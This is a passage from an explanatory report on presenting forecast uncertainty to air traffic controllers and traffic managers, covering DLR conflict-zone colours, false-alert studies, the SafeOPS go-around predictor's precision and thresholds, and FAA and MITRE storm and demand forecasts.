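| Over 100 minutes | 18 | 16 (89%) |

If the band covered 68% of short flights, the chance of missing five out of five would be about one in 300. Four of these flights were between seven and nine minutes shorter than planned, while the model's standard deviation for them was less than five minutes. For one ten-hour flight, the standard deviation was 57 minutes and the error was under 7 minutes. The bands were apparently too narrow for short flights and too wide for long ones, and the short flights are closest to the trips the method is meant for. Kandoria and colleagues attribute the misses to changes made during the flight and expect automated aircraft to follow their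 plans more strictly. The test on airliners can't confirm this, though it may be true.

### Red, orange and green conflict zones

Nöhren, Ohneiser and Joy of the German Aerospace Center (DLR) have built a display that gives each conflict zone a colour instead of a percentage. It covers conflicts 5 to 20 minutes ahead. They presented it at a German aerospace conference in 2025 in *Uncertainty-Aware Conflict Detection Algorithm and Conflict Area Visualization for Air Traffic Controllers*.

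The software surrounds each aircraft with an ellipsoid, a flattened ball with a horizontal radius of 2.5 nautical miles, so that two ellipsoids touch when the aircraft are 5 nautical miles apart. It then simulates the flights many times with different winds, speeds and pilot reaction times. Pilots take an average of 17 seconds to begin changing heading or altitude and 25 seconds to begin changing speed. The ellipsoids grow where these factors make an aircraft's position less certain. The probability of a conflict at a given place is the share of simulations in which the two ellipsoids overlap there.

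Places with a probability above 90% are red, those between 40% and 90% are orange, and those below 40% are green. The software draws one boundary around all the places of each colour, which keeps the map tidier than dozens of overlapping ellipses would. A second window shows height against time, but it marks the whole conflict as a single red bar, without the different levels of risk.

Nöhren and colleagues chose the thresholds as working assumptions that an operator could change, and an operator would need to change them. With the errors in the earlier crossing example, two aircraft on course to collide in 20 minutes would have a 68% chance of losing separation and would appear in orange. They would not turn red until about 12 minutes before the collision. The pair predicted to pass 7 miles apart would appear in green despite a one-in-three chance of losing separation. Several people who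 tried the display objected to the green because they associated it with safety.

The percentages behind the colours may not match real frequencies either. For each aircraft, the software calculates a window of possible arrival times at each point, using speeds up to 15% above or below the expected one. A flight due at a crossing point in 20 minutes could arrive in 17 to 24 minutes. Two aircraft due there five minutes apart, which is more than 35 miles at cruising speed, would have overlapping windows and could count as a conflict. The participants rated how realistic the results looked, but nobody compared the probabilities with what happened to real traffic.

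### What ten ratings can support

Eight air traffic scientists and two master's students, all from DLR, evaluated the display. Two of the scientists had qualified as controllers, and one still worked as a controller. In a session of 30 to 45 minutes, each person watched a presentation and a demonstration, tried some example conflicts, and rated 13 statements from 1 to 10.

The general concept scored 8.2 on average. The maps scored highest, with an average of 8.9 and no score below 8. Six people gave the colours 8 or more, but three gave them between 3 and 5. Half the group rated the height display 6 or lower. Six people rated the speed of the calculations between 3 and 5 because the conflict zones took over ten seconds to update, long enough for an aircraft at cruising speed to fly more than a mile.

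The shares that Nöhren and colleagues report imply that the ten scores for the concept were one 6, one 7, five 8s, one 9 and two 10s. The 95% confidence interval for the average is about 7.3 to 9.1, so the favourable score is probably not due to which colleagues happened to be available. But the interval applies only to people like these, who rated a tool from their own institute after its developers had explained it. The paper doesn't report the two controllers' scores separately, and two scores would be too few to show what controllers in general think. If half of all controllers disliked the display, there would still be a 25% chance that two chosen at random would both like it.

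A small group is much better at finding faults. If 30% of users would object to a feature, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten will object. The complaints about green and about slow updates are therefore probably the most useful results of the evaluation. Nöhren and colleagues suggest showing the numerical probability beside the colour, which would make a 35% probability shown in green harder to mistake for safety.

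The evaluation could not show whether the coloured zones improve control. Participants did not use an ordinary conflict display for comparison. They also did not have to keep simulated traffic apart, so there were no decisions to measure. A stronger test would give working controllers the same traffic with and without the zones and record when they acted, which pairs of aircraft they moved unnecessarily and which conflicts they missed.

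### Does a "possible" alert help?

The German colours are a form of graded alert. With a single threshold, a controller can get the same warning for a 45% risk as for a 99% one. Lowering the threshold catches more conflicts but produces more false alerts. With two thresholds, software can mark some conflicts as likely and others as possible. A controller might act on the likely ones and check the possible ones again in a few minutes, when the forecast will be better.

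*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports two experiments that tested this idea on student pilots. In the first, 12 students used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target, as a stand-in for flying, while a small traffic display in the corner showed other aircraft. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and the students had to pick out those that would come within 3 miles. In one session the alert was either on or off. The other session added a middle level, an amber border or a spoken "traffic traffic", for aircraft that would pass at 3 or 4 miles.

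The third level gave no overall benefit. Students responded faster with it when the cursor was easy to control, but slower when the cursor was hard to control. This is a problem for controllers, who would need the help most in heavy traffic. By contrast, earlier work by Sorkin and colleagues, which Wickens and Colcombe cite, found that graded alerts improved detection when the other task was hard.

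The design of the alerts may partly explain the disappointing result. Wickens and Colcombe's counts for the first experiment show how often each signal meant a real conflict.

| Signal | Two-level alert | Three-level alert |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 78% were conflicts | 81% were conflicts |
| Middle level | Not used | 48% were conflicts |
| No alert | 29% were conflicts | 28% were conflicts |

The extra level hardly made the other two more reliable. A student who saw red could be only slightly surer of a conflict than with two levels, and more than a quarter of the aircraft with no alert were conflicts, so students still had to check them. A graded alert whose top level was right 95% of the time might have done better. More than half of the aircraft in the experiment were conflicts, whereas a controller sees many pairs of aircraft for every real conflict. The experiment is a good reason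 not to assume that a third level helps, but it doesn't rule out a benefit for controllers with a better-designed alert and more than ten seconds between cases.

### False alerts in real control rooms

The main worry about false alerts is the "cry-wolf" effect, in which people respond slowly or not at all because so many earlier warnings were wrong. Wickens and Colcombe distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alert sounds, from reliance, which is trusting that all is well when it is silent. False alerts reduce compliance, and missed conflicts reduce reliance. In their second experiment, lowering the threshold of the two-level alert raised the share of conflicts it caught from 78% to 91%, but also raised the share of harmless aircraft it flagged from 29% to 47%. Students complied less, yet they did better at both flying and judging conflicts. They could leave the traffic display unattended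 for longer because they knew that the alert's silence was now more reliable.

Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in American en route centres and 44% of those around airports were unnecessary. They based these estimates on how long alerts lasted, how often controllers responded and when they responded.

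Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for a cry-wolf effect in radar records of 497 alerts at five facilities. They classed 47% as false, close to the "at least half" that a British controller had estimated for another tool. At facilities with more false alerts, controllers did not miss true alerts or respond late to them more often, and aircraft did not lose separation more often. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

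That last finding limits what can be concluded about trust from the study. A controller who has already turned an aircraft doesn't depend on the alert, so a high false alert rate can do little harm to the response. False alerts might slow the response when a controller is overloaded and the alert is the first sign of trouble, which is also when the alert matters most. With only five facilities to compare, the study could also have missed a modest effect. Still, the records come from working controllers dealing with real alerts, so they are better evidence of whether a false alert rate around 50% slows controllers down than students' reactions in a laboratory.

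The false alert rate can be far higher. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, examined all 315 short-term alerts that one system in West African upper airspace produced between January and November 2023. Three experienced controllers reviewed the alerts and judged 313 (99.4%) to be false. In a survey of 26 controllers, 19 said that false alerts increased their workload and 10 that they reduced their situation awareness. Seven said they simply inhibited the alerts, which means they would not respond to a true one either, while the other 19 analysed each alert before acknowledging it. The system recorded no incident in those 11 months, perhaps because the controllers had other, more accurate warnings that came earlier. Two true alerts were too few to measure whether responses had become slower.

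Neither a bubble nor a graded alert would have solved this problem. In 229 of the 315 cases, the system had failed to combine two sources of position data and was comparing an aircraft with a duplicate of itself. The two positions were almost identical, so software that calculated a probability from them would have reported a near-certain conflict and coloured it red. Diack and colleagues recommend fixing how the system combines its data. They also recommend asking controllers not to close a flight's record before the aircraft has left their airspace, because closing it early triggered some of the other false alerts.

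## A go-around predictor whose percentages controllers did not want

In a go-around, an aircraft breaks off its landing, climbs away and tries again. Pilots do this on about three approaches in a thousand, typically because the approach has become unstable or something is blocking the runway. Go-arounds are a standard safety measure, but they can give a tower controller a sudden problem. On a runway used for both landings and take-offs, the controller often lets an aircraft take off between two arrivals. If the second arrival then goes around, both aircraft may be climbing close together on routes that cross. The pilots have to fly the aircraft before they talk to anyone, so the controller may not hear from them for several tens of seconds.

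SafeOPS, a research project led by the Technical University of Munich, tried to predict go-arounds early enough for the controller to prepare. Its developers trained machine-learning models on nearly two years of weather reports and aircraft position data from two major European airports. The controllers they consulted liked the idea of a warning, but most did not want to see the probability of a go-around.

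### Fifteen go-arounds caught and twenty missed

Humm and Abate (2022), in *Human Factors Analysis of the Impact of Providing Probabilistic Risk Information*, give results for an early model that makes its prediction when the aircraft is 4 nautical miles from the runway. At an approach speed of 140 knots, that is about 1 minute 45 seconds before landing. They measure the model's performance by its precision and recall:

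precision = correct alerts ÷ all alerts

recall = correct alerts ÷ all go-arounds

Neither figure shows how many alerts a controller would see, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of approaches that end in a go-around. In the SafeOPS data it was about 35 in 10,000.

| Per 10,000 approaches | Airport 1 | Airport 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.897 | 0.911 |
| Recall | 0.428 | 0.214 |
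| Go-arounds caught | 15 | 7 |
| Go-arounds missed | 20 | 28 |
| False alerts | 2 | 1 |

The model gives about nine correct alerts for every false one at Airport 1, and about ten at Airport 2. It misses four go-arounds for every three it catches at Airport 1, and nearly four for every one at Airport 2. One sentence in the study confuses false alerts with missed go-arounds, and reports one miss for every eight go-arounds caught at both airports.

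Overall accuracy would be a poor way to judge this tool. Go-arounds are so rare that a program that never gave an alert would be right on 99.65% of approaches, and the Airport 1 model is right on about 99.78%. A controller still learns a great deal from the model's alerts, because the chance of a go-around is about 90% after an alert, compared with 0.35% across all approaches. Without an alert, the chance falls only to 0.20%, so the absence of an alert adds very little information.

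The "90% confidence" in SafeOPS publicity is the model's precision, the share of its alerts that turn out to be right, not the probability that a particular flight will go around. Suppose the model gives 100 alerts, 80 for flights with a 98% chance of a go-around and 20 for flights with a 58% chance. About 90 of the alerts will be right, but no flight has a 90% chance. If all the alerts look the same, the controller can't tell which flights are less likely to go around.

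### Earlier warnings catch fewer go-arounds

Controllers wanted the warning as early as possible. All nine whom Humm and Abate interviewed said that an earlier prediction would help them plan, and they thought a prediction at 4 miles was almost too late to be useful. They generally first check an arriving aircraft's label when the aircraft is 8 to 10 miles out. *SafeOPS Final Project Results Report* (Beller, Abate and colleagues, 2023) gives the performance of later models at four distances.

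| Distance from runway | Time to runway at 140 knots | Airport 1 precision | Airport 1 recall | Airport 2 precision | Airport 2 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 miles | 51 seconds | 88% | 40% | 88% | 34% |
| 4 miles | 1 min 43 s | 91% | 25% | 87% | 21% |
| 6 miles | 2 min 34 s | 78% | 21% | 91% | 8% |
| 8 miles | 3 min 26 s | 90% | 15% | 70% | 5% |

The later model for Airport 1 predicts 25% of go-arounds at 4 miles, compared with 43% for the early one. At 8 miles, the distance controllers would prefer, the models miss at least 85% of go-arounds at both airports. Many of these approaches probably still look normal at that point, in which case no model could identify them from speed, height and weather.

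Some of the precision figures are also based on very few alerts. The Airport 2 percentages match a test on 129 go-arounds, a fifth of the 646 in the data. If so, the 91% precision at 6 miles comes from 10 correct alerts out of 11, and the 70% at 8 miles from 7 out of 10. The 95% confidence interval for the 91% is about 62% to 98%, so the apparent gain in precision between 4 and 6 miles could easily be due to chance.

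### Nine controllers and a percentage

Humm and Abate's study drew on eleven workshops between July 2021 and February 2022. The nine controllers they interviewed each spent four hours in a workshop. The predictor was not yet ready for a live trial, so the controllers watched animations of recorded traffic on an imitation radar screen. When the tool predicted a go-around, the aircraft's marker and call sign changed colour. The design also put the letters "GA" and a percentage beside the call sign.

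All nine controllers were satisfied with a colour change as the signal, and seven found orange or magenta acceptable. Most advised against red, which they associate with emergencies. The controllers were much less happy with the percentage.

| View of the percentage | Controllers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Would find it less distracting to have only an alert above a threshold, typically 90% or more | 6 |
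| The number could look like part of the call sign | 4 |
| The number is hard to understand and distracting | 2 |
| Understood what the number meant | 2 |
| Wanted to see whether the probability was rising or falling | 1 |

The counts are only a rough guide because these were open discussions. The interviewers did not put every question to everyone, and some controllers changed their minds as they talked. The objections also differ in kind. Call signs often contain digits, so an "85" next to one could be misread as part of it, but moving the number to another line, as the controllers suggested, would remove that risk. Difficulty in understanding the number is a more basic objection, though only two controllers clearly raised it. Some also wanted to know how the tool arrived at the figure.

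Humm and Abate argue more generally that people handle probabilities badly. They cite one bias that pulls people's interpretations towards 50% and another that pushes them away from it, and add that a user might ignore the number. The interviews did not test whether controllers had either bias, and nobody compared decisions made with and without the percentage. The study is good evidence of what these nine people preferred after seeing a mock-up, but weak evidence that the number would have made their decisions worse.

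A better argument for leaving out the number comes from another part of the workshops. The controllers went through their tasks step by step, first as they do them now and then as they would with the tool. They considered one prediction close to 100% and another of 50% or less, and said they might hold a waiting departure in either case, because safety comes before capacity. If a controller would take the same action at both probabilities, knowing which one applies doesn't help.

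In good visibility, however, with two aircraft in the same wake category (a measure of how much turbulence an aircraft leaves behind), the controllers might let the departure go and watch the arrival closely, particularly if the chance of a go-around was low. They also said their response would depend on the tool's accuracy, and contrasted an accurate 80% with an inaccurate 100%. That contrast is about forecast calibration, and it suggests that at least some of them understood the problem with the number very well.

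Humm and Abate recommend showing only go-arounds that are highly likely, even though the tool will then miss many. They would mark these with a colour and the letters "GA" and, if necessary, give up some warning time to make the alerts more accurate. An alert should also not disappear without notice to the controller. Seven controllers said extra details, such as the weather or the stability of the approach, should appear only on request. Seven also said that how often they used the tool would depend on its reliability, and that they would want to switch it off if the predictions were poor.

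### What a correct or false alert does to traffic

The project then tested how controllers might act on the alerts. *Impact Evaluation of the Developed Decision Support Concept* (Beller, Kurth and colleagues, 2022) describes simulations with five controllers in four workshops between May and September 2022, and a fifth workshop for debriefing. Each run lasted four or five minutes. The controllers had to fit departures into gaps of 5 or 6 miles between arrivals, in weather that prevented them from separating aircraft by eye. The departure route conflicted with the path of an aircraft going around.

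In the comparison runs, there was no alert, and the arriving aircraft either landed or began a go-around 0.9 miles from the runway. In the other runs, an alert appeared when the aircraft was 6, 4 or 2 miles away, and some of these alerts were false. Beller and colleagues measured how close aircraft came to each other, how often the controller had to act immediately to keep them apart, and how much coordination was needed. To assess capacity, they recorded whether the departing aircraft used its planned gap and how many aircraft landed.

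| Alert | Safety | Workload | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, at 6 miles | Better | Lower | Lower |
| Correct, at 4 miles | Better | Lower | Unchanged |
| False, at 6 or 4 miles | Unchanged | Higher | Lower |
| Correct or false, at 2 miles | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The alert at 2 miles came too late because the departing aircraft already had permission to take off. For an arrival flying at 140 knots, the alert would have come only about 28 seconds before the go-around began. At 4 and 6 miles, a correct alert let the controllers avoid situations that would have required immediate action. They could also coordinate with colleagues earlier, when they were less busy, and sometimes didn't need to coordinate at all.

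How much a false alert disrupts traffic depends on where the departing aircraft is. If it has not yet entered the runway, the controller can keep it waiting, and the airport loses one departure slot. If it is already rolling, the controller can let it go and brief the arriving pilots on a different go-around route, which causes little disruption if they land after all. The difficult case is a departure lined up on the runway without permission to take off. If the controller holds it there, it blocks the runway, and the controller has to order the arriving aircraft to go around.

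In that last case, the response to the alert makes the prediction come true. An aircraft that would have landed goes around, so a simple log of alerts and outcomes would count the false alert as correct, and the controller wouldn't learn that it was false. To measure precision once the tool was in use, developers would have to separate the go-arounds that controllers ordered from those that pilots began themselves.

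The controllers in the simulations knew beforehand whether a go-around would happen, because go-arounds are too rare to occur by chance in a few short runs. Beller and colleagues acknowledge this as an important limitation. The results show what a controller can do with an alert, but not how much a controller who doesn't know the outcome would trust it. Someone who suspects a false alert may wait for further signs and lose the time that made the alert useful in the simulations.

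### How many go-arounds would benefit

In the final report, Beller and colleagues calculate that for every 10,000 approaches, the tool would make about seven go-arounds safer but cause a loss of capacity in about three approaches. These figures apply to the simulated traffic, which they chose because the tool should help most there. They estimate that the relevant weather occurs about 25% of the time, dense enough traffic 25% to 50%, and conflicting routes 10% to 25%.

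About 900 go-arounds would occur in 300,000 approaches, or roughly 17 months of traffic at Airport 1. Multiplying 900 by the three shares leaves 6 to 28 in which the tool could make a difference. Beller and colleagues use 30, close to the top of this range, and estimate a safety benefit in about ten cases and a loss of capacity in about four. Even ten may be too many, because with the later models' recall of 21% to 25% at 4 miles, 30 go-arounds would produce only six to eight useful warnings, and six go-arounds would produce one or two. But multiplying the shares assumes that go-arounds are no more common in bad weather. If they are more common, the number of relevant cases is higher.

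A few warnings might still justify the tool if each prevented a dangerous encounter. The project did not compare the tool's costs and benefits in money. Beller and colleagues recommend that comparison as a next step and expect it to show how precise the alerts must be for the tool to be worth using.

### The decision behind a 90% threshold

Under the SafeOPS requirements, the display should show a prediction only when the probability of a go-around is above a set minimum. The controller gets either an alert or no alert, with no percentage. The forecast is as uncertain as it was with the percentage shown, but whoever sets the minimum decides in advance, for every flight, how much doubt is acceptable.

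As in the earlier staffing example, the best threshold depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Suppose the probabilities are well calibrated, a correct alert brings a benefit B, and a false one has a cost C. An alert is worth giving when its expected benefit is greater than its expected cost:

probability × B > (1 − probability) × C

This is true whenever the probability is above C ÷ (B + C).

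| Cost of a false alert compared with the benefit of a correct one | Best threshold |
|---|---|
| One ninth as large | 10% |
| Equal | 50% |
| Nine times as large | 90% |

A 90% threshold therefore makes sense if a false alert does nine times as much harm as a correct alert does good. The controllers' other answers don't fit this ratio well. Some said that an aircraft landing after a predicted go-around is "not a real problem", and Humm and Abate, summarizing the interviews, treat it as a possible loss of capacity, not a danger. The controllers also said they might hold a departure for a prediction of 50% or less. If they mean this, a 90% threshold withholds warnings they would have acted on.

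Controllers may still have good reasons to prefer a high threshold. False alerts distract them and can make them ignore later ones. A false alert can also cause an unnecessary go-around, which uses fuel and puts the pilots under pressure. About half of the conflict alerts controllers already receive are false, but they can often dismiss one after a glance at the radar. A tower controller can't check a go-around prediction so easily, because the approach may still look normal. These harms could be large, but nobody has shown that they are nine times the benefit of a correct alert, so the 90% threshold is a preference for now.

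A threshold of 90% is also different from a precision of 90%. If the model alerts only when the probability is at least 90%, and its probabilities are calibrated, more than 90% of alerts should be right, because their average probability is above the threshold. Most of the later models' precision figures are below 90%, so either the developers used a lower threshold or the stated probabilities are too high. A controller who hears "90%" needs to know whether it is the threshold or the precision.

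With its single 90% threshold, this alert would look the same at 91% and 99%, and would not appear at 89%. It also would not show a rise from 40% to 80%, which could be a useful sign. Only one controller wanted to follow the probability over time, and there would be little trend to see because the later models make predictions at only four distances. If the probability hovered around the threshold, the alert could appear, vanish and reappear, which is the kind of distraction the controllers wanted to avoid. Software could reduce this by turning the alert on at 90% and off only below, say, 70%.

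### What controllers need to learn in training

Because the screen shows no percentage, training has to cover what the display leaves out, above all that the absence of an alert doesn't mean the aircraft will land. At Airport 1, more than half of all go-arounds would come without a warning, even with the early model. The models use data on the aircraft and the weather, so they also can't anticipate a go-around that a controller orders for some other reason. Beller and colleagues say that controllers must never treat the absence of an alert as a reason to let a departure enter the runway or take off.

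This may be harder to follow than it sounds. A controller who has seen 50 quiet approaches end in landings has learned very little about the tool, because nearly all approaches end in landings anyway, but may still feel that it is reliable. The simulations didn't examine whether controllers would gradually become less prepared for unannounced go-arounds, which Beller and colleagues say would take long-term studies.

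Controllers would also need to know how often alerts are right, and whether this varies with distance. At Airport 1, the later models' alerts are right 91% of the time at 4 miles but only 78% at 6 miles, and showing both in the same colour would hide the difference. Controllers would learn this slowly from experience. Airport 1 has about 585 approaches a day, so the early model would give about one alert a day and a false one every ten days. A controller who handled a tenth of those arrivals would see an alert every ten days and a false one about every 100 days. Some false alerts would also go unnoticed because the controller had ordered the aircraft to go around.

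Regular reports on the tool's performance could fill this gap. They would have to give separate figures for each airport and distance, and developers would need to update them after any change to the model or the threshold. Humm and Abate suggest letting users review data on how the tool has performed in service. Seven of their nine controllers wanted an official document explaining the tool's colours and limitations. One warned that a document covering every possible situation would soon become too long to be practical. Two wanted instruction on how to respond when the likelihood was below 100%, as it is in practice for every alert.

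### Percentages for people with more time

All nine controllers said the value of detailed information depended on the traffic and weather. If an aircraft was 8 to 10 miles out and there was little other traffic, they could use more information to make a better plan. In a busy period, they wouldn't have time to look at it. A design that kept the simple alert on the radar screen and showed the percentage on request would suit both situations.

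The models' predictions are least firm at these longer distances, so a high threshold would leave most go-arounds without an early alert. A controller with time to spare might act on a 30% chance, for example by waiting a little before sending a departure onto the runway. If the arrival then looked stable at 4 miles, the controller would have lost little time.

Someone who plans the landing sequence an hour ahead could have even more use for low probabilities. In an invented example, gusty wind gives each of the next 40 arrivals a 2% chance of going around. A SafeOPS-style alert with a 90% threshold would show nothing, but if the flights are otherwise independent, the chance of at least one go-around is 55%. The planner could leave a spare gap in the sequence for an aircraft that goes around.

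## Traffic flow forecasts in the United States, from weather confidence metrics to SMART

A line of thunderstorms can close many of the routes into New York for hours. American traffic managers have to decide well before the storms arrive how many flights to send towards them. They decide early because the usual measures hold flights at the gate, which doesn't affect aircraft that have already taken off, and because airlines need time to adjust schedules and fuel (Matthews, Veillette and colleagues, 2017, *Translating Convective Weather Forecasts into Strategic Traffic Management Decision Aids*).

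If the manager restricts traffic and the storms miss the region, flights wait on the ground while open airspace goes unused. If the manager waits and the storms arrive, aircraft already in the air have to hold, take a long detour or divert to another airport.

### One forecast, two decisions

In an invented example, 60 flights are due to cross a region between 18:00 and 19:00, and the central forecast is that storms will leave room for 40. Each unused slot carries a penalty of 1 point, because a flight has waited on the ground unnecessarily, and each flight that arrives when there is no room carries a penalty of 3 points. A narrow forecast gives equal chances of room for 36, 40 or 44 flights, while a wide one gives equal chances of room for 20, 40 or 60.

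| Flights the manager allows | Average cost, narrow forecast | Average cost, wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5.3 | 26.7 |
| 36 | 4.0 | 25.3 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

For instance, allowing 40 flights under the wide forecast brings a penalty of 60 units if there is room for only 20, none if there is room for 40, and 20 units if there is room for 60, an average of 26.7. The manager should therefore allow 36 flights under the narrow forecast but only 20 under the wide one, although the central forecast is the same.

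The difference arises because an unused slot and a flight too many are not equally bad. If they were, the best choice would be to allow 40 flights in both cases, regardless of the interval.

The width of the forecast could still affect when the manager acts. Suppose a forecast two hours later will show exactly how much room there will be, but some flights will have taken off by then, and rerouting them will cost 10 units. Acting now costs 4 units under the narrow forecast and 20 under the wide one, so the manager should act now if the forecast is narrow and wait if it is wide.

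### How storms become a percentage

Traffic managers already had several storm forecasts, but these could contradict one another, and none predicted the effect on traffic. Matthews and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory describe planning discussions in which the command centre, local traffic managers and airlines each had their own preferred forecast and tolerance for risk.

The FAA's *Confidence Metrics* describes a display meant to give its users a common estimate of how uncertain the weather's effect on airspace is. The display is part of the NextGen Weather Processor, which forecasts storms up to eight hours ahead. Uncertainty about the effect on airspace can differ from uncertainty about the weather itself. For example, a storm with an uncertain path may have little effect on traffic if every possible path misses the busy routes.

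The display shows the effect as permeability, which is 100% when traffic can flow freely and 0% when storms severely restrict a region. Matthews and colleagues calculate it by drawing possible routes across the region and sorting each into one of four classes, based on how long an aircraft would spend in weather that pilots avoid and how severe that weather is. A passable route counts as 1, a route that needs acceptable detours as 0.8, an uncertain one as 0.5 and an impassable one as 0. If ten routes cross a region and four are passable, one needs detours, two are uncertain and three are impassable, the permeability is (4 + 0.8 + 1 + 0) ÷ 10, or 58%.

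They compared permeability with actual traffic between Cleveland and New York on 139 days from 2011 to 2015 and found that fewer aircraft crossed when permeability was low. Sometimes the two didn't match, for understandable reasons. On 13 June 2014, permeability began to recover at about 3:30 in the afternoon while traffic kept falling, to 11 aircraft an hour. The storms had moved on to the New York airports, and managers were holding New York flights on the ground.

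To forecast permeability, the researchers trained a machine-learning model on data from 13 regions in the north-eastern United States for the summers of 2013 and 2014, and held back the summer of 2015 for testing. The inputs came from four kinds of forecast. Two show individual storms, one by projecting their current movement and the other by simulating the atmosphere. The other two give probabilities of thunderstorms over wide areas.

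The model also compares successive runs of the same weather simulation. If four runs issued at different times all predict storms over a region at 18:00, the forecast is generally more trustworthy than if two of them don't. The model uses this information and the record of past forecasts to estimate the probability of each level of permeability at each hour. Software can then draw a prediction interval from these probabilities.

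### From a probability of being right to a shaded band

For an earlier version, *Forecast Confidence Measures for Deterministic Storm-scale Aviation Forecasts* (Veillette, Iskenderian and Matthews, 2014) defined "confidence" differently, as the probability that the forecast had put a region in the right blockage category. The four categories were none, low (1–15% of the region blocked), medium (16–50%) and high (51–100%).

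The model gave each category an internal score, then converted the scores to probabilities by comparing them with past outcomes. The probabilities were well calibrated for "none" and "high", which the researchers consider the most important categories for operations. They were less reliable for "low" and "medium" in forecasts more than two hours ahead. This is a weakness because deciding how many flights to allow is hardest when a manager expects partial blockage.

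A six-hour forecast for 1 September 2012 shows why the probabilities of the other categories matter too. It predicted medium blockage for a region over Illinois, with 48% confidence. From that number alone, a manager couldn't tell whether the remaining 52% lay mostly with lighter or heavier blockage. The model's full output showed that high blockage was nearly as likely as medium, and high blockage is what happened. A manager who had seen all four probabilities would have had reason to prepare for worse weather. The forecast category was right in the other three regions, where confidence ranged from 45% to 57%, but four regions on one day are only an illustration.

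The later display shows the distribution as a chart, with a green, yellow or red background for low, medium or high weather impact. A blue line shows average permeability for each of the next eight hours, and purple shading above and below it shows the range of probable values. The purple shading is a prediction interval, but the FAA does not say what percentage of outcomes it is meant to cover, so a manager could not safely use it to choose a rate.

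The FAA also treats the average as the most likely value, which can be badly wrong. Suppose a line of storms is equally likely to cross a region, leaving it 10% permeable, or pass to the north, leaving it 90% permeable. The blue line would be at 50%, a value that almost certainly won't occur. A note naming the two possibilities would help more than the band, as with the delayed flow in the London example.

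Converting permeability into a number of flights adds a second source of uncertainty. Matthews and colleagues found a range of traffic levels at any given permeability. The highest rates usually came just after storms began and lasted only a few five-minute periods, probably because they required too much work from controllers. Matthews and colleagues suggest that planners could set a rate near the maximum for a short storm and closer to the median for a long one. A band around permeability does not include this variation, so a manager who converts its ends directly into flights per hour will get too narrow a range.

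Managers might not see the band unless they look for it. The concept's main screen would list five regions around New York, with a colour for the expected impact in each hour. Managers would have to follow a link beside a region to see the chart with the shaded band. That keeps the overview simple, but a yellow square would look the same whether the forecast was nearly certain or could easily turn out green or red. A thicker border on the uncertain squares would at least show managers which charts to open.

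Matthews and colleagues' software ran in real time at several American facilities in the summers of 2014 to 2016. The comparison with traffic is good evidence that permeability measures something real, but it can't show whether managers who see the band choose better rates. The FAA says the confidence metrics are still being tested and asks users for feedback, but it gives no results from users.

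### Probabilities for crowded sectors

Storms reduce the available airspace, but traffic managers also have to forecast how many flights will need it. Researchers at MITRE, a research corporation in Virginia, spent several years working on how to present the uncertainty in those demand forecasts.

The American sector display of the time showed the highest number of aircraft expected in each 15-minute period. A square turned red if the aircraft already in the air were enough to exceed the sector's alert threshold. It turned yellow if the total exceeded the threshold only when flights still on the ground were counted. Wanke and colleagues call this a crude estimate of uncertainty. With a threshold of 18 and a forecast of 21, the square would be yellow whether 2 or 18 of those aircraft were airborne, although the forecast with only 2 airborne is much less certain. The manager also could not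 tell from either colour whether the chance of exceeding the threshold was 80% or 20%.

In 2003, Wanke and colleagues considered it an open question whether traffic managers should see such probabilities. They cite a simulation in which controllers estimated how likely they were to intervene in possible conflicts. Some used the whole range of probabilities, while others nearly always answered 0% or 100%. People who think in the second way might get little from a display that distinguishes 60% from 75%.

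Wanke and Greenbaum, in *Incremental, Probabilistic Decision Making for En Route Traffic Management*, consider the simpler change of replacing the forecast count with the median of the likely counts. Long-range counts tend to be too low because some flights have not yet filed plans, and the median would correct this without giving anyone more to read. But it would not help a manager decide when to act. Zobell (2004), in *Risk management decision support for Traffic Flow Management*, expected people to struggle to make good decisions with probabilistic forecasts unless software helped them.

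Wanke and Greenbaum therefore had software process the probabilities. Their method plans for a congested period at 90, 60 and 30 minutes ahead. At 90 and 60 minutes, the options are to do nothing, reduce the chance of congestion to 60%, or reduce it to 50%. At 30 minutes, the target is always 50%, so there are nine possible sequences. The program simulates the traffic many times under each sequence, including cancellations, late departures and unexpected flights, and compares the resulting delays. A manager could then choose the sequence with the lowest expected delay.

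The 50% target leaves an even chance of exceeding the threshold. Wanke and Greenbaum point out that managers already accept roughly this risk when they match the most likely demand to the most likely capacity. They argue that any excess would probably be small by 30 minutes ahead. Their simulation treated each sector's capacity as known because nobody had a practical way to forecast its uncertainty, so it left out much of what makes traffic hard to plan on a stormy afternoon.

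MITRE researchers also designed a display that coloured each square by the probability of exceeding the threshold and gave more detail when the user pointed at it. In *Visualizing Uncertainty*, a doctoral thesis from Calgary, Zuk (2008) analysed a mock-up of the display using published principles of graphic design. Zuk pointed out that colours have no natural order, but most people know the order of traffic lights. The pure red and green would exclude many colour-blind users, including around 10% of men by the figure Zuk cites. Large areas of strong colour could also tire the eyes, and paler squares would make the black numbers easier to read.

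Zuk suggested using more shades and possibly removing the numbers, but noted that managers might use the numbers to anticipate a change from green to yellow. Keeping them seems safer until someone has watched managers at work. Zuk also thought movement or flicker could draw attention to an important change on a display that people monitor for hours. These are an expert's criticisms of a design that its makers had not yet evaluated, so they identify likely faults but don't show whether the probabilities would improve decisions.

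A further problem appears when these displays are compared.

| Display | Meaning of red |
|---|---|
| Sector alerts described by MITRE | Aircraft already airborne are enough to exceed the threshold |
| MITRE mock-up | The probability of exceeding the threshold is high |
| Overview of the FAA's confidence metrics | The expected weather impact is high, however uncertain the forecast |

A manager who moved from one display to another could easily mistake a colour that showed probability for one that showed impact, or the reverse. Showing impact as a colour and probability as a number would distinguish the two.

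### SMART and its critics

The FAA's newest planning system forecasts both demand and weather effects. In June 2026, the FAA announced a contract with Air Space Intelligence, which already made route-planning software for airlines (*MODERN SKIES*, 2026). The 12-year contract, worth about $875 million, covers a replacement for the FAA's traffic flow system and an addition to it called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories).

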